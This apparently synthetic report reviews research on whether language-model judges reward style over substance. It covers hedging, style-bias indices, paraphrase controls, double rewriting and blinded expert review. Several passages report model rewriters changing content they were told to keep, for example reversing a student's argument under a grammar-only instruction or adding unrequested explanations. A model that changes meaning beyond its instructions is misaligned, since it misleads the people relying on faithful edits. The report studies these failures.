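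A follow-up experiment edited hedges and boosters separately, with three of the judges. A program added hedges to the confident versions until they had 7.0 per 1,000 words, and all three judges gave lower scores. Removing the added boosters from the confident versions significantly changed only Claude's scores. This fits the idea that hedges matter more than boosters. But adding boosters to the hedged versions also lowered all three judges' scores. Perhaps words inserted by a program make a sentence clumsy whatever they mean, or perhaps "clearly" and "may" read badly together. If inserted words do make sentences clumsy, that could also explain part of the penalty for added hedges.

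Evaluators should therefore match the control to the revisions. If the revisions have slightly fewer hedges than the originals, the control should too. Comparing an extremely confident version with an extremely hedged one can show that a judge is sensitive to confidence, but it will overstate how much an ordinary rewrite gains from sounding more confident.

### Is expressed confidence style or substance?

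This report counts expressed confidence as style, and sometimes that is clearly right. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* used an answer key to determine which answers were correct, so adding phrases of doubt couldn't make a right answer wrong. Yet as a judge, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers, but only 73.7% once they sounded uncertain. In another test, a Llama judge preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time over those of the weaker GPT-3.5, but only 22.8% of the time once GPT-4o's answers contained expressions of uncertainty.

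A research paper or an essay has no answer key, and its hedges are often part of the claim. Suppose that in one version of the minimum wage essay the policy "did not reduce employment", and in another it "may not have reduced employment". A later study that found a fall in employment would contradict only the first version, so the hedge changes the substance. But "the study clearly found no effect" and "the study found no effect" would be wrong in the same circumstances, so they differ only in style. An evaluator can test each changed sentence by asking whether the same discovery would refute both versions.

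Some of the hedged paraphrases in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment change the meaning of the original. In one example from their own paper, rewriting a text while preserving its content becomes only "seeking to preserve" it. In another, "evaluate" becomes "attempt to assess". These are weaker claims because an attempt can fail. The confident paraphrases sometimes make claims stronger. The statement that papers in different styles also differ in content becomes a claim that they "invariably differ", which a single exception would disprove.

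The rewriting instructions required the rewriter to preserve the strength and scope of every claim, but also to choose wording with "greater room for alternative interpretations" where the meaning permitted. A sentence with more possible interpretations usually commits its author to less, so the second requirement made it hard to avoid weakening claims.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues used several automatic checks to test whether the rewritten passages kept the original content. Embeddings of the rewritten and original passages had a similarity of at least 0.997, where 1 is the maximum, and a comparison of the words used gave at least 0.992. These scores are weaker evidence of preserved content than they seem, because between 57% and 80% of the sentences were unchanged, and changing "shows" to "may show" barely alters a passage's vocabulary.

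A third tool, AlignScore, estimates whether two texts are factually consistent. The hedged versions scored lowest, at 0.895, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones. Removing hedges and boosters raised the hedged versions' score to 0.935. Macharla Vasu and colleagues infer that AlignScore is sensitive to such words. They may be right, though a tool that checks factual consistency should react when a hedge changes the claim. Since the score stayed below 0.965, the hedged versions may also have changed in other ways.

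There is still a good argument that the judges were wrong. The tables of results were meant to be the same in every version, yet all six judges gave the confident versions better marks for evidence, as well as for soundness and significance. Hedging a claim makes it weaker but doesn't change the quality of the experiment behind it. A careful reviewer should also object when a confident claim goes beyond its evidence, which presumably happens more often in rejected papers. Yet Claude gave the confident version the higher score about seven times as often as the hedged one among both accepted and rejected papers, so its scores don't seem to have depended on whether the confidence was deserved.

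Hedging doesn't always lower scores, however. In Baumann and colleagues' study, the rewritten papers contained more hedging words than the originals but scored higher. The rewrites also answered a reviewer's complaints, some of which may have been about overclaiming, and doing so may have outweighed any penalty for hedging.

For the essays, the evaluator could keep every qualification that affects a claim and change only decorative emphasis. The 0.7 would then be easier to interpret as a preference for style. In a second control, the evaluator could also remove the qualifications and report the effect separately.

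### Measuring style and substance together

Ji and colleagues built a larger set of controlled rewrites, called SciStyleBench, to test judges of research ideas. They took 600 ideas from conference papers and had a model write variants of each, giving 15 versions per idea including the original. Some variants change only the presentation, such as by adding grand language or overconfidence. Others change the substance. A "hollow" version loses its supporting content, a "flawed" one gains a logical error, and an "enriched" one gains useful information. The rest combine changes, such as by presenting a flawed idea in confident language.

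Judges scored all 9,000 texts under three conditions: with no background literature, with papers from the same field, and with papers chosen for the particular idea. Two human annotators checked a sample of the style-only rewrites and found that about 93% kept the original substance. The paper's text gives the sample as 320 pairs and its table as only 240, probably because the table leaves out two of the eight kinds of rewrite. The most extravagant style kept the substance in 87.5% of pairs, so about one in eight of those rewrites changed more than style.

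Ji and colleagues use three measures:

- The *style bias index* is the average size of the score difference when only the style changes. Lower is better.
- The *substance recognition rate* is how often the judge gives the stronger version of an idea a strictly higher score.
- The *adversarial win rate* is how often a strong idea in plain language beats a weak one in persuasive language.

A judge that gave every text a 6 would have a perfect style bias index of 0, but it would also score 0 on the other two measures, which count a tie as a failure. OpenReviewer's near-constant scores, described in the opening section, are a real example. When Ji and colleagues asked it to consider the influence of style before scoring, its index fell to 0.008 in one condition, while its other two scores were 0.

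The adversarial win rate has a similar weakness. The strong idea is always the one written plainly, so a judge that punished persuasive language would score perfectly. Something like this may have happened when another model gave a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, warnings about style. Its adversarial win rate rose from 0.90 to 1.00, but its substance recognition fell from 0.80 to 0.50 and its style bias index doubled from 0.64 to 1.28. Ji and colleagues call this over-correction.

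### A problem with the style index

Ji and colleagues' formula for the style bias index uses three versions of an idea: the styled text (s), a plain version (0) and an ordinary paraphrase (p). If J is the judge's score, the index is the average of

|(Jₛ − J₀) − (Jₚ − J₀)|.

They describe the plain version as the neutral reference and the paraphrase as a control for the effect of rewording. But J₀ appears once with each sign inside the outer bars, so it cancels and leaves

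|Jₛ − Jₚ|.

The plain version's score therefore has no effect on the index. If the plain version scores 6.0, the paraphrase 5.8 and the styled text 6.8, the index is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the plain version had scored 2 or 9. The paraphrase's score does affect the index, so any accidental quirk in the paraphrase can change the result.

Taking absolute values causes a second problem. It makes negative differences positive, so random noise adds up instead of cancelling. If a judge ignores style and gives each text a 5 or a 6 by coin toss, the two versions will get the same score half the time and differ by one point the other half. The index will be 0.5, although the judge has no style bias. The average signed difference would be close to 0.

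The average index across Ji and colleagues' four general-purpose judges was 0.566. An unbiased judge whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, like several of those that reviewed the ICLR papers, would get about 0.56 from noise alone. Noise doesn't necessarily explain all of the 0.566, though. The most stable of the four judges averaged 0.28, so the standard deviation of its scores must have been below 0.5. Without repeated scores for the same text, we can't tell how much of each judge's index comes from style.

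Macharla Vasu and colleagues' results show the same problem in real data. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average absolute difference was 1.20 points between native-like and non-native-like papers and 1.23 between confident and hedged ones. An index that ignores the sign of each difference would be nearly equal for these two comparisons, but only the second showed a consistent preference.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines a judge as unbiased if its expected score stays the same after a change that preserves facts and logic, or E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)], where T is the change and s the score. Averaging over many texts cancels random errors in both directions, but it also cancels real biases that run in opposite directions, for instance if grand language raises the scores of weak ideas and lowers those of strong ones. Reporting the average signed score change for each kind of text would therefore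 help, along with how much repeated scores of an unchanged text differ.

When Ji and colleagues restyled the ideas and ranked them again, 4.6% of the top 5 and 15.9% of the top 30 changed. These changes matter if a laboratory funds only the top ideas, but because the judge's scores are noisy, some of them might have happened even if it had scored the same texts twice.

### Can an add-on make judges less sensitive to style?

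Ji and colleagues also trained a small model to advise a judge. The model reads an idea, names its style, estimates how far it departs from neutral presentation and writes an instruction, such as not to reward elaborate wording. The judge receives this advice with the idea and then scores the idea. During training, the judge stayed fixed while the small model learned to produce advice that led the judge to the same scores as ideal advice would have.

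Averaged over the four general-purpose judges and three conditions, the style bias index fell from 0.566 to 0.501. Substance recognition rose from 0.504 to 0.759, and the adversarial win rate from 0.554 to 0.899. Simply asking the judges to think about style had done much less, with scores of 0.581, 0.551 and 0.571. The averages for the individual judges, without and with the add-on, are less uniform:

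| Judge | Style bias index | Substance recognition | Adversarial wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-4B** | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |

The index improved for the two smaller judges and got worse for the two larger ones. The larger judges' increase may be partly harmless, because a judge that starts using more of the scale will show bigger differences of every kind, including random ones. But it means that the add-on mainly helped the judges recognise substance, and the evidence that it reduces sensitivity to style is weak.

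Most of the gains in substance recognition are too large to be due to chance, although the published standard errors are far too small. Ji and colleagues give a standard error of 0.0012 for a rate of 0.86, but that is the variance for 100 pairs. The standard error is its square root, about 0.035. DeepSeek's gain from 0.62 to 0.69 is therefore close to what chance could produce, while Qwen3.5-27B's gain from 0.46 to 0.88 is not.

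It is less clear that the add-on would work on other texts. If its training examples came from the same recipes as the test, it may have learned to recognise those recipes, including the hollow and flawed ones, rather than style in general. Before using it on student essays, an evaluator would need to repeat the positive controls on essays with their evidence removed and on essays in styles absent from the add-on's training examples.

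## What if the paraphrase itself changes the content?

A paraphrase control measures the effect of style only if it keeps the original's content, and language models often change content they were told to keep. If the controls for the 200 invented essays also correct mistakes or make claims bolder, part of the 0.7 points attributed to style is actually due to those changes. An evaluator can check the controls for such changes or use *double rewriting*, which cancels the effect of some of them.

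### What rewriters change

Rewriters often change how certain a claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each paraphrase with its source without knowing which was which, and found that their certainty differed in 37.5% to 64% of pairs, depending on the rewriter. Across these paraphrases and a set of news-style rewrites, three of the five models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they softened them, and the other two did both about equally.

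Some of these differences may be errors by GPT-5.4 mini, because a mistake in either direction counts as a change. The task was also hard for the 129 human raters, who agreed only weakly, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But random mistakes should be equally common in both directions, so they don't easily explain why three models strengthened claims so much more often than they weakened them.

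Belem and colleagues then told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same level of certainty. The share of paraphrases with changed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the models now strengthened claims about as often as they softened them. Even with equal numbers of stronger and weaker claims, a paraphrase control could still lower the mean score, because the judges of the ICLR papers in the previous section lowered scores more for added hedges than they raised them for added confidence.

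Rewriters can also reverse an argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their first drafts after comments from an expert. Three models revised the same drafts with the same comments, under instructions that ranged from general improvement to correcting only the grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for the cars. Under the grammar instruction, Claude Haiku kept the conclusion but dropped the "perhaps", and it changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the opposite conclusion.

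The expert's comments also covered claims and evidence, so a model that changed the content may have been following the comments instead of the grammar instruction. But the comments can't explain all the changes, because emotional wording changed even more without them. When told to make minimal edits, the models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

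Some rewrites add content that nobody asked for. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o was told to make a chatbot's reply more positive and change nothing else. The original reply asked the user to explain the phrase "task rabbit", but GPT-4o's rewrite dropped the question and described the service of that name.

The kind of damage depends on the rewriter. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), models edited documents repeatedly. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which mostly altered content. An evaluator who only looks for missing content will therefore overlook most of the damage by a stronger model.

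### Checking whether the content survived

The quickest check is to compare the embeddings of the original and the control, but their similarity can be high even when the two contradict each other. Embedding models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, and adding "not" leaves most of those words unchanged. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get similar embeddings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. A control that changed "the minimum wage did not reduce employment" to "the minimum wage reduced employment" could therefore pass this check.

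Embeddings also respond to changes that leave every claim intact. Abdulhai and colleagues base much of their case that the models altered the essays' meaning on a map of embeddings. On that map, the models' revisions moved the essays far in one direction, while the students' revisions moved them shorter distances in many directions. Fewer pronouns and more formal vocabulary could produce some of that movement without changing an argument. The reversed reason about self-driving cars is clearer evidence of a changed meaning, but a few examples can't show how common such reversals are.

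An *entailment model* estimates whether one text follows from another, so it should detect contradictions between the original and the control. An evaluator needs to test both directions. Testing whether the control follows from the original catches invented details, but it misses softened claims and omissions. For example, "the minimum wage may not have reduced employment" follows from "the minimum wage did not reduce employment", and a control with half the evidence missing still follows from the original. Testing whether the original follows from the control should catch both faults.

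In a related task, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, asked 11 models whether a table or figure supported a claim from a scientific paper, before and after a language model rewrote the claim. Some rewrites made the claim more cautious, for example by changing an exact "46.6%" to "approximately 46.6%". Overall accuracy changed little, but after cautious rewriting all 11 models became more inclined to call a claim supported. Even when the evidence refuted the claim, the probability of a "supported" verdict rose by 2 to 9 percentage points.

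A more thorough check lists the claims in each version and matches them one by one. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, built such a tool to measure how often reviewers of the same paper make the same criticisms. To test whether a model's wording could affect the results, he had GPT-6 Luna rewrite two human-written reviews of each of 800 papers, either by polishing the language or by writing a new review from an outline of the old one's points. Luna then listed the criticisms in each version, with a supporting quotation for every criticism, and grouped those that described the same problem in the same part of the paper. It matched 94.7% of the original criticisms after polishing and 86.2% after rewriting from an outline. Controls made by editing the full text therefore seem more likely to preserve the content than controls rebuilt from a list of points.

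The unmatched 5.3% and 13.8% may include criticisms that survived the paraphrase but that Luna failed to list or match. Gusev compared Luna's groupings of criticisms from different reviews with the majority verdict of three other models. Luna found 78.4% of the matches in the majority verdict, and 83.6% of the matches it made were also in that verdict. No person checked the groupings. Matching two copies of an unchanged review would show how much of the apparent loss comes from Luna's errors.

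Some changes would pass this check even if the tool made no mistakes. Two criticisms count as the same if one fix would answer both, so "the proof is wrong" would match "the proof may be wrong". The percentages also cover only the original's criticisms, not any that the rewriter invented. For the essays, an evaluator could match claims from the original to the rewrite and back, then compare the numbers, negations and qualifications within each matched pair.

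Even so, matching claims can reveal changes that embeddings miss. Between ICLR 2026 and ICLR 2027, the share of criticisms that reviewers of the same paper had in common rose from 12.0% to 21.3%. The embedding similarity of whole reviews, on a scale Gusev adjusted for subject area, rose only from 0.65 to 0.66.

Human readers can notice any of these changes, but they disagree about which ones matter. Four researchers in language processing judged 282 of Wu and colleagues' rewritten claims and found that 81.8% kept the original meaning. Two people answering at random, each saying "same meaning" 82% of the time, would agree on about 70% of the claims, and the researchers agreed only somewhat more often. Based on the published figures, when one researcher saw a change in meaning, a second would have seen it roughly four times in ten. One reader's approval is therefore weak evidence that a control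 kept the original meaning. It would help to have at least two readers and ask them a specific question, such as whether the same discovery would refute both versions.

How faithful a rewrite was also depended on its purpose. The researchers accepted 90.0% of the claims in which a model had only inserted a decorative word, but 74.5% of those it had rewritten to appeal to reviewers. This complicates paraphrase controls, which often have to imitate the more persuasive style.

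### Rewriting twice

Checks will not catch every unintended change. The method in *RATE* accepts that rewriters make such changes and tries to cancel their effect on the score. As before, R is the judge's score. Let Re(y, 1) be the result of rewriting text y to have some attribute, such as a formal tone, and Re(y, 0) the result of rewriting it to lack that attribute. For a text that already has the attribute, the *single-rewrite estimate* of its effect is

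R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)),

which compares the original with a rewrite. The *double-rewrite estimate* replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite:

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

For a text that lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so the estimate is R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)). The overall effect is the average of these estimates over all the texts, including those that start with the attribute.

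Reber and colleagues illustrate the difference with an attribute that should have no effect at all, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did and had GPT-4o rewrite them. A reward model gave one review and its two rewrites these scores:

| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | It wsa great to see smoe | Yes | −7.6 |
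| **Rewrite** | Great to see some | No | −5.6 |
| **Rewrite of the rewrite** | It was great to see some | Yes | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of starting with a vowel is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. This difference comes from the typos in the original text, which GPT-4o corrected without being asked. The double-rewrite estimate compares two texts without typos and gives the correct effect, −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

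The method rests on two assumptions:

1. The rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o should be as likely to correct a typo when it adds a vowel as when it removes one.
2. The effect of those changes on the score adds to the effect of everything else. Correcting a typo should be worth the same in a review that starts with a vowel as in one that does not.

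To see why these are enough, write the score as a + b. Here a depends on the attribute and on content that the rewriter leaves alone, and b depends on everything the rewriter might change by accident. The second assumption allows this split. By the first, b has the same average, b̄, after one rewrite as after two. The expected difference is then

(a₁ + b̄) − (a₀ + b̄) = a₁ − a₀,

which is the effect of the attribute alone. The single-rewrite estimate keeps the original's own b, typos included, so nothing cancels it. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average and approaches the true effect as the number of texts grows. They present the assumptions as sufficient conditions and don't claim that they always hold.

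The first assumption fails if changes build up from one rewrite to the next. GPT-4o can correct a typo only once, but a text can sound more certain with each rewrite. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain than the source after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. A steady build-up would push the estimate up for texts that start with the attribute and down for texts that start without it, or the reverse. These errors would cancel only if the two groups were equally large, and an evaluator who starts only from original essays has just one group.

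The second assumption rules out the interactions described in the opening section. It would not have held for Freedman's raters, because the value they gave to correct mechanics depended on how well organised the essay was.

Double rewriting also leaves a change of content in the text and cancels only its effect on the score. In another of the film reviews, GPT-4o turned "My girlfriend" into "An ex-girlfriend" so that the review would start with a vowel, and the second rewrite began "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewritten texts contain the same invented break-up, so comparing them is fair, but neither has exactly the same content as the original.

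### Tests with known answers

Reber and colleagues tested the method in cases where they knew roughly the right answer. In the vowel experiment, they gradually increased the number of typos. Both the single-rewrite estimate and the *naive estimate*, which compares the average scores of reviews with and without the attribute, wrongly showed a growing penalty for vowels. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

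The next test used a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, where length should have little effect on the result. The researchers drew a series of samples of about 9,000 reviews each, increasing the correlation between length and positive sentiment from one sample to the next. The naive estimate of length's effect rose with the correlation. Both rewriting methods put the effect near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew.

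In the most extreme sample, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. A regression could not have separated length from sentiment, for the same reason that it can't separate length from other improvements when every essay grows by exactly 30%. Rewriting avoids this problem by creating the missing short positive reviews and long negative ones.

A third test measured the effect of helpfulness on a reward model's scores across samples in which helpfulness was increasingly correlated with complexity. Nobody knew the true effect, but it should have been the same in every sample. The double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant, while the naive estimate grew with the correlation.

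The vowel test suits the method because GPT-4o reliably corrects typos in both directions. None of the three tests used unintended changes known to depend on the direction of the rewrite, so they don't show how inaccurate the estimate becomes when the first assumption fails.

An evaluator could apply double rewriting to the controls for the invented essays. The originals average 6.0, and the controls, which are in the revisions' style, average 6.7. Suppose the same rewriter puts the controls back into the originals' style, and these versions average 6.4. The new style then accounts for only 0.3 of the 0.7-point gain. The other 0.4 comes from changes that remain after the second rewrite, such as corrected grammar or an unrequested explanation. If those changes are corrections that help the reader, subtracting the full 0.7 as the effect of style would underrate the rewriting.

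### When length bias shrinks

Reber and colleagues also applied double rewriting to several reward models that had done well on a public benchmark. The apparent effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were all much smaller than under the naive estimate. They suggest that much of the length bias reported for such models comes from comparing averages, which attributes to length the effects of whatever else is better about the longer answers.

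One of these models came from the company NCSOFT, which designed it to correct several suspected biases in an earlier model, including a preference for length. The new model looked much less biased than the earlier one under the naive estimate, but the improvement was smaller under double rewriting, presumably because there had been less bias to remove. The new model may also have started to penalise complexity. A correction based on a correlation can therefore remove credit for qualities that often come with length.

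Because a paraphrase may change the content, large corrections like the one for the invented essays deserve some distrust. There, a length coefficient of 4 lowered the revisions' win rate from 70% to 58%. If length alone had a coefficient of 1 and the rest reflected better content in longer essays, the adjusted win rate would be about 67%.

The results don't show that Chatbot Arena's style control overcorrects by a similar amount. The naive estimate pools answers to different questions, whereas Arena compares two answers to the same question and adjusts for each chatbot's strength. Arena also uses human voters, who may respond to length differently than a reward model does.

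The double-rewrite estimate also partly reflects changes in content. When GPT-4o lengthened a list of SSD advantages, it spelled out the abbreviation and began to elaborate on each point. A judge might reasonably value the added explanation, so the estimated value of length depends on what the rewriter adds.

### One rewriter for both versions

Reber and colleagues use double rewriting to study what judges reward. A related method could test whether revisions are better than originals, though this extends their idea and is not one of their results. The evaluator passes both versions through the same neutral rewriter and has the judge compare the outputs. The evaluator tells the rewriter to use plain prose and a fixed format and to keep every claim, qualification and mistake. The rewriter should be a different model from the one that wrote the revisions, since a model may leave its own stylistic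 habits in place.

The paraphrase controls should go through the rewriter as well. They have the same content as the originals, so the two should receive equal scores once they are in the same style. Suppose the invented essays get these mean scores:

| Version | Before neutral rewriting | After neutral rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| **Control** | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| **Revision** | 7.0 | 6.9 |

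The gap between originals and revisions shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4. The controls still score 0.1 above the originals, which suggests that the rewriter left in a little of the new style. If it left the same amount in the revisions, about 0.3 of their advantage comes from content.

Both the original essay and its revision have to go through the rewriter. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for making reward models less sensitive to style, neutralises the style of only the preferred answer. If that answer then loses, its earlier score may have depended on style, but the rewriter may also have damaged the answer. Rewriting only the revised essays would create the same uncertainty.

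The neutral rewriter can also erase a real improvement. Suppose a student's essay says in its second paragraph that employment fell after the minimum wage rose, but concludes that employment did not fall, and the revision removes the contradiction. The neutral rewriter might remove it from the original too, just as GPT-4o corrected typos that nobody had mentioned. The judge would then see two consistent essays and find no improvement.

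In the example above, suppose the whole 0.3 comes from repairs of this kind and the neutral rewriter makes two thirds of the same repairs to the originals. The originals then gain 0.2, and only 0.1 of the improvement remains visible. In *RATE*, both texts in a comparison come from the same original, so they start with the same faults. Here the originals have more faults than the revisions, so the rewriter improves the originals more and its effect doesn't cancel.

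To estimate how often the neutral rewriter corrects content, the evaluator can add contradictions and wrong figures to 40 of the essays, remove steps from their arguments, and count how many of these faults survive rewriting. If the rewriter repairs most of them, a gain that vanishes after neutral rewriting could have been real. Rewriting one paragraph at a time should help, because the rewriter can't fix a contradiction between two paragraphs if it never gets them together, though it could still correct a mistake within a paragraph.

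The opposite problem arises if the neutral rewriter has to make every text the same length. It will cut more from the revisions, which are 30% longer, and may remove the evidence that made them better. Comparing each text's claims before and after the paraphrase would reveal this.

A gain that remains after neutral rewriting is therefore easier to interpret than one that disappears, provided it is larger than the gap between the originals and the controls. But the gain still depends on the judge's opinion of the content. If a revision contains an invented statistic, a faithful rewriter will preserve it, and the judge may reward it again.

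## Can blinded expert review settle whether a revision is better?

Experts can check claims that a model judge doesn't verify, such as an invented statistic in a revised essay. In *blinded review*, they don't know which text is the revision or who produced it. This keeps their opinion of machine-written prose out of the marks, provided they don't recognise it, but the style itself can still influence them. Blinded review can settle whether a large gain is real if enough experts mark enough essays and check the facts, but it can rarely do so for a gain of a tenth of a point.

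### A protocol for the 200 essays

Suppose economics teachers are to judge the invented essays. The evaluator could organise the review in six steps:

1. Fix the marking guide before anyone sees a score, including which mark decides the question and how large a gain would matter.
2. Put all the texts in the same font and layout, and delete file names, tracked changes and any notes from the rewriter. Leave the wording alone.
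3. Give each teacher only one version of any essay, chosen at random, with about as many originals as revisions in each pile and the order shuffled.
4. Ask for separate marks for correctness, completeness and clarity.
5. Have at least two teachers mark each text in a random sample, without consulting each other, to measure how far they agree.
6. Once the marks are in, ask the teachers which texts they think a model revised.

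A teacher who sees both versions can often work out which came second, and may reward it for fixing a fault that the other still has. Showing each teacher only one version avoids this, and Pan and colleagues followed a similar rule with their human judges, but it loses some precision. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) report in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* that judges agree more when they compare a paragraph with an edited version of itself. A second panel could therefore compare the versions side by side, as long as the evaluator reports that panel's verdict separately.

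To assess correctness, the teachers should note every claim they believe is false or unsupported instead of relying on an overall impression. They need the essay's sources and enough time to look things up. Even then they will miss some errors. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, describe an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. The evaluator can plant 20 false claims in a few extra essays and count how many the teachers catch. If they catch only six, their finding no errors in the revisions is weak evidence that the revisions are correct.

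### What does blinding remove?

Hiding a text's source from reviewers matters because a label can change the marks they give. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated documents labelled as human-crafted or AI-generated. The lawyers' mean rating for language quality was 4.33 under the human label and 3.88 under the AI label. They preferred the document with the human label in 18 cases and the one with the AI label in 4, and had no preference in 11. The label seemed to affect the students even more. Teachers who knew that a model had revised an essay might similarly mark it down, even if the revision had improved it.

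An AI label doesn't always lead to a poor verdict. For its 2026 conference, the artificial intelligence association AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the authors and committee members who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews on several dimensions, including technical accuracy. According to Baumann and colleagues, respondents preferred them on six of nine criteria but also thought them more likely than the human reviews to contain technical errors. Since everyone saw the labels, we can't tell whether or how the labels affected these opinions.

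Blinding fails if experts recognise the rewriter's prose. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models*, cite a 2021 study in which people could not tell human-written from machine-written text, but that study predates ChatGPT. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' 2024 study, the 18 professional writers agreed on recurring faults in machine-written prose, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. A reader who knows these faults can look for them. Software can detect even light editing. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 peer reviews in which five detection programs often classified human-written reviews as machine-written after a model had only polished them. Teachers may not notice what a program can detect, so the protocol has them guess.

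Suppose the teachers correctly guess whether a text was revised 65% of the time. They may have recognised the model's style, but they may also have assumed that the better essays were the revised ones. In the second case, a real improvement would make their guesses more accurate even if their marks were unbiased. To measure the bias directly, the evaluator can give the teachers 40 unrevised essays, telling half the teachers that a model revised them and the other half nothing. If the false label lowers the mean mark by 0.2, teachers who recognised every revision would probably mark the revisions about 0.2 lower too.

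### Experts reward padding too

Experts who don't know where a text came from can still respond to its style. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested this at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They chose one review of each of ten papers and padded it by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and restating the headings as sentences. This raised the mean length from 268 to 755 words without adding useful information. Then 458 researchers with relevant expertise each rated either the original or the padded version of one review. None had seen the original reviews beforehand or been told that the experiment concerned length.

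The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. The researchers also rated four separate criteria on five-point scales, and padding raised all of them:

| Criterion | Gain from padding |
|---|---|
| **Coverage** | 0.83 |
| **Constructiveness** | 0.37 |
| **Substantiation** | 0.31 |
| **Understanding** | 0.25 |

People who had supervised other reviewers at the conference favored the padded versions by less (0.39) than ordinary reviewers did (0.58), but there were only 124 of them, so they may not be less susceptible to padding.

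The invented essays grew by 30%, while these reviews nearly tripled in length, so padding should affect the essays less. But the reviews gained most on coverage, which suggests that padding is most likely to inflate the essays' completeness mark. A checklist of specific requirements, like the one suggested earlier for model judges, would help because repeating a point would not raise the mark.

Kim and colleagues describe a randomised study at ICLR 2025 in which 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. Blinded evaluators found the revised reviews more informative, but they were also longer. Some of the evaluators' preference could reflect a bonus for length like the one Goldberg and colleagues measured, although reviewers often need more words to respond to good feedback.

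Expert ratings carry some information about substance. Goldberg and colleagues describe an older study in which researchers wrote a fictitious medical manuscript with known flaws and sent it out for review. Editors tended to rate reviews higher when they reported more of the flaws. But experts with a personal interest in the outcome make poor judges. At NeurIPS 2022, authors rated reviews that recommended rejecting their own papers 1.4 points lower than those that recommended acceptance. So neither the students nor the people who built the rewriter should mark the essays.

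### Wrong answers that read well

Wu and Aji tested whether judges put correctness ahead of length and grammar. (Their paper is separate from *Style Over Substance?* by Macharla Vasu and colleagues.) They had GPT-4 answer 40 general-knowledge questions in 12 ways and corrected the answers by hand where it had not followed instructions. Some answers were correct, some had minor or major factual errors, and others had spelling or grammatical mistakes. Each type had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. They paired each question's 12 answers with one another in both orders, which gave 5,280 comparisons.

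The judges were 377 crowd workers, GPT-4, Claude-1 and 20 "experts", who judged only 200 of the comparisons. These experts held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but weren't specialists in the subjects of the questions. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into ratings on the usual leaderboard scale:

| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
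| **Correct** | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| **Correct, half as long** | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| **Several minor factual errors** | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| **Several major factual errors** | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| **Correct, grammatical mistakes** | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The crowd workers rated answers with major errors above correct answers half as long. The errors were obvious: one answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The two models penalised major errors more than the crowd workers did, but they penalised bad grammar even more. Both also rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. Preferring the longer of two correct answers may be reasonable, since it can include more useful advice, but that doesn't justify choosing a wrong answer over a correct one because it is longer.

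The experts came closest to putting correctness first. Compared with answers containing major errors, they rated ungrammatical but correct answers 216 points higher and short correct answers 137 points higher. But each type of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, so each rating has a margin of error of roughly 100 points, and the 137-point gap could be partly due to chance. The experts also spent only about two minutes on each comparison, which left little time to check facts.

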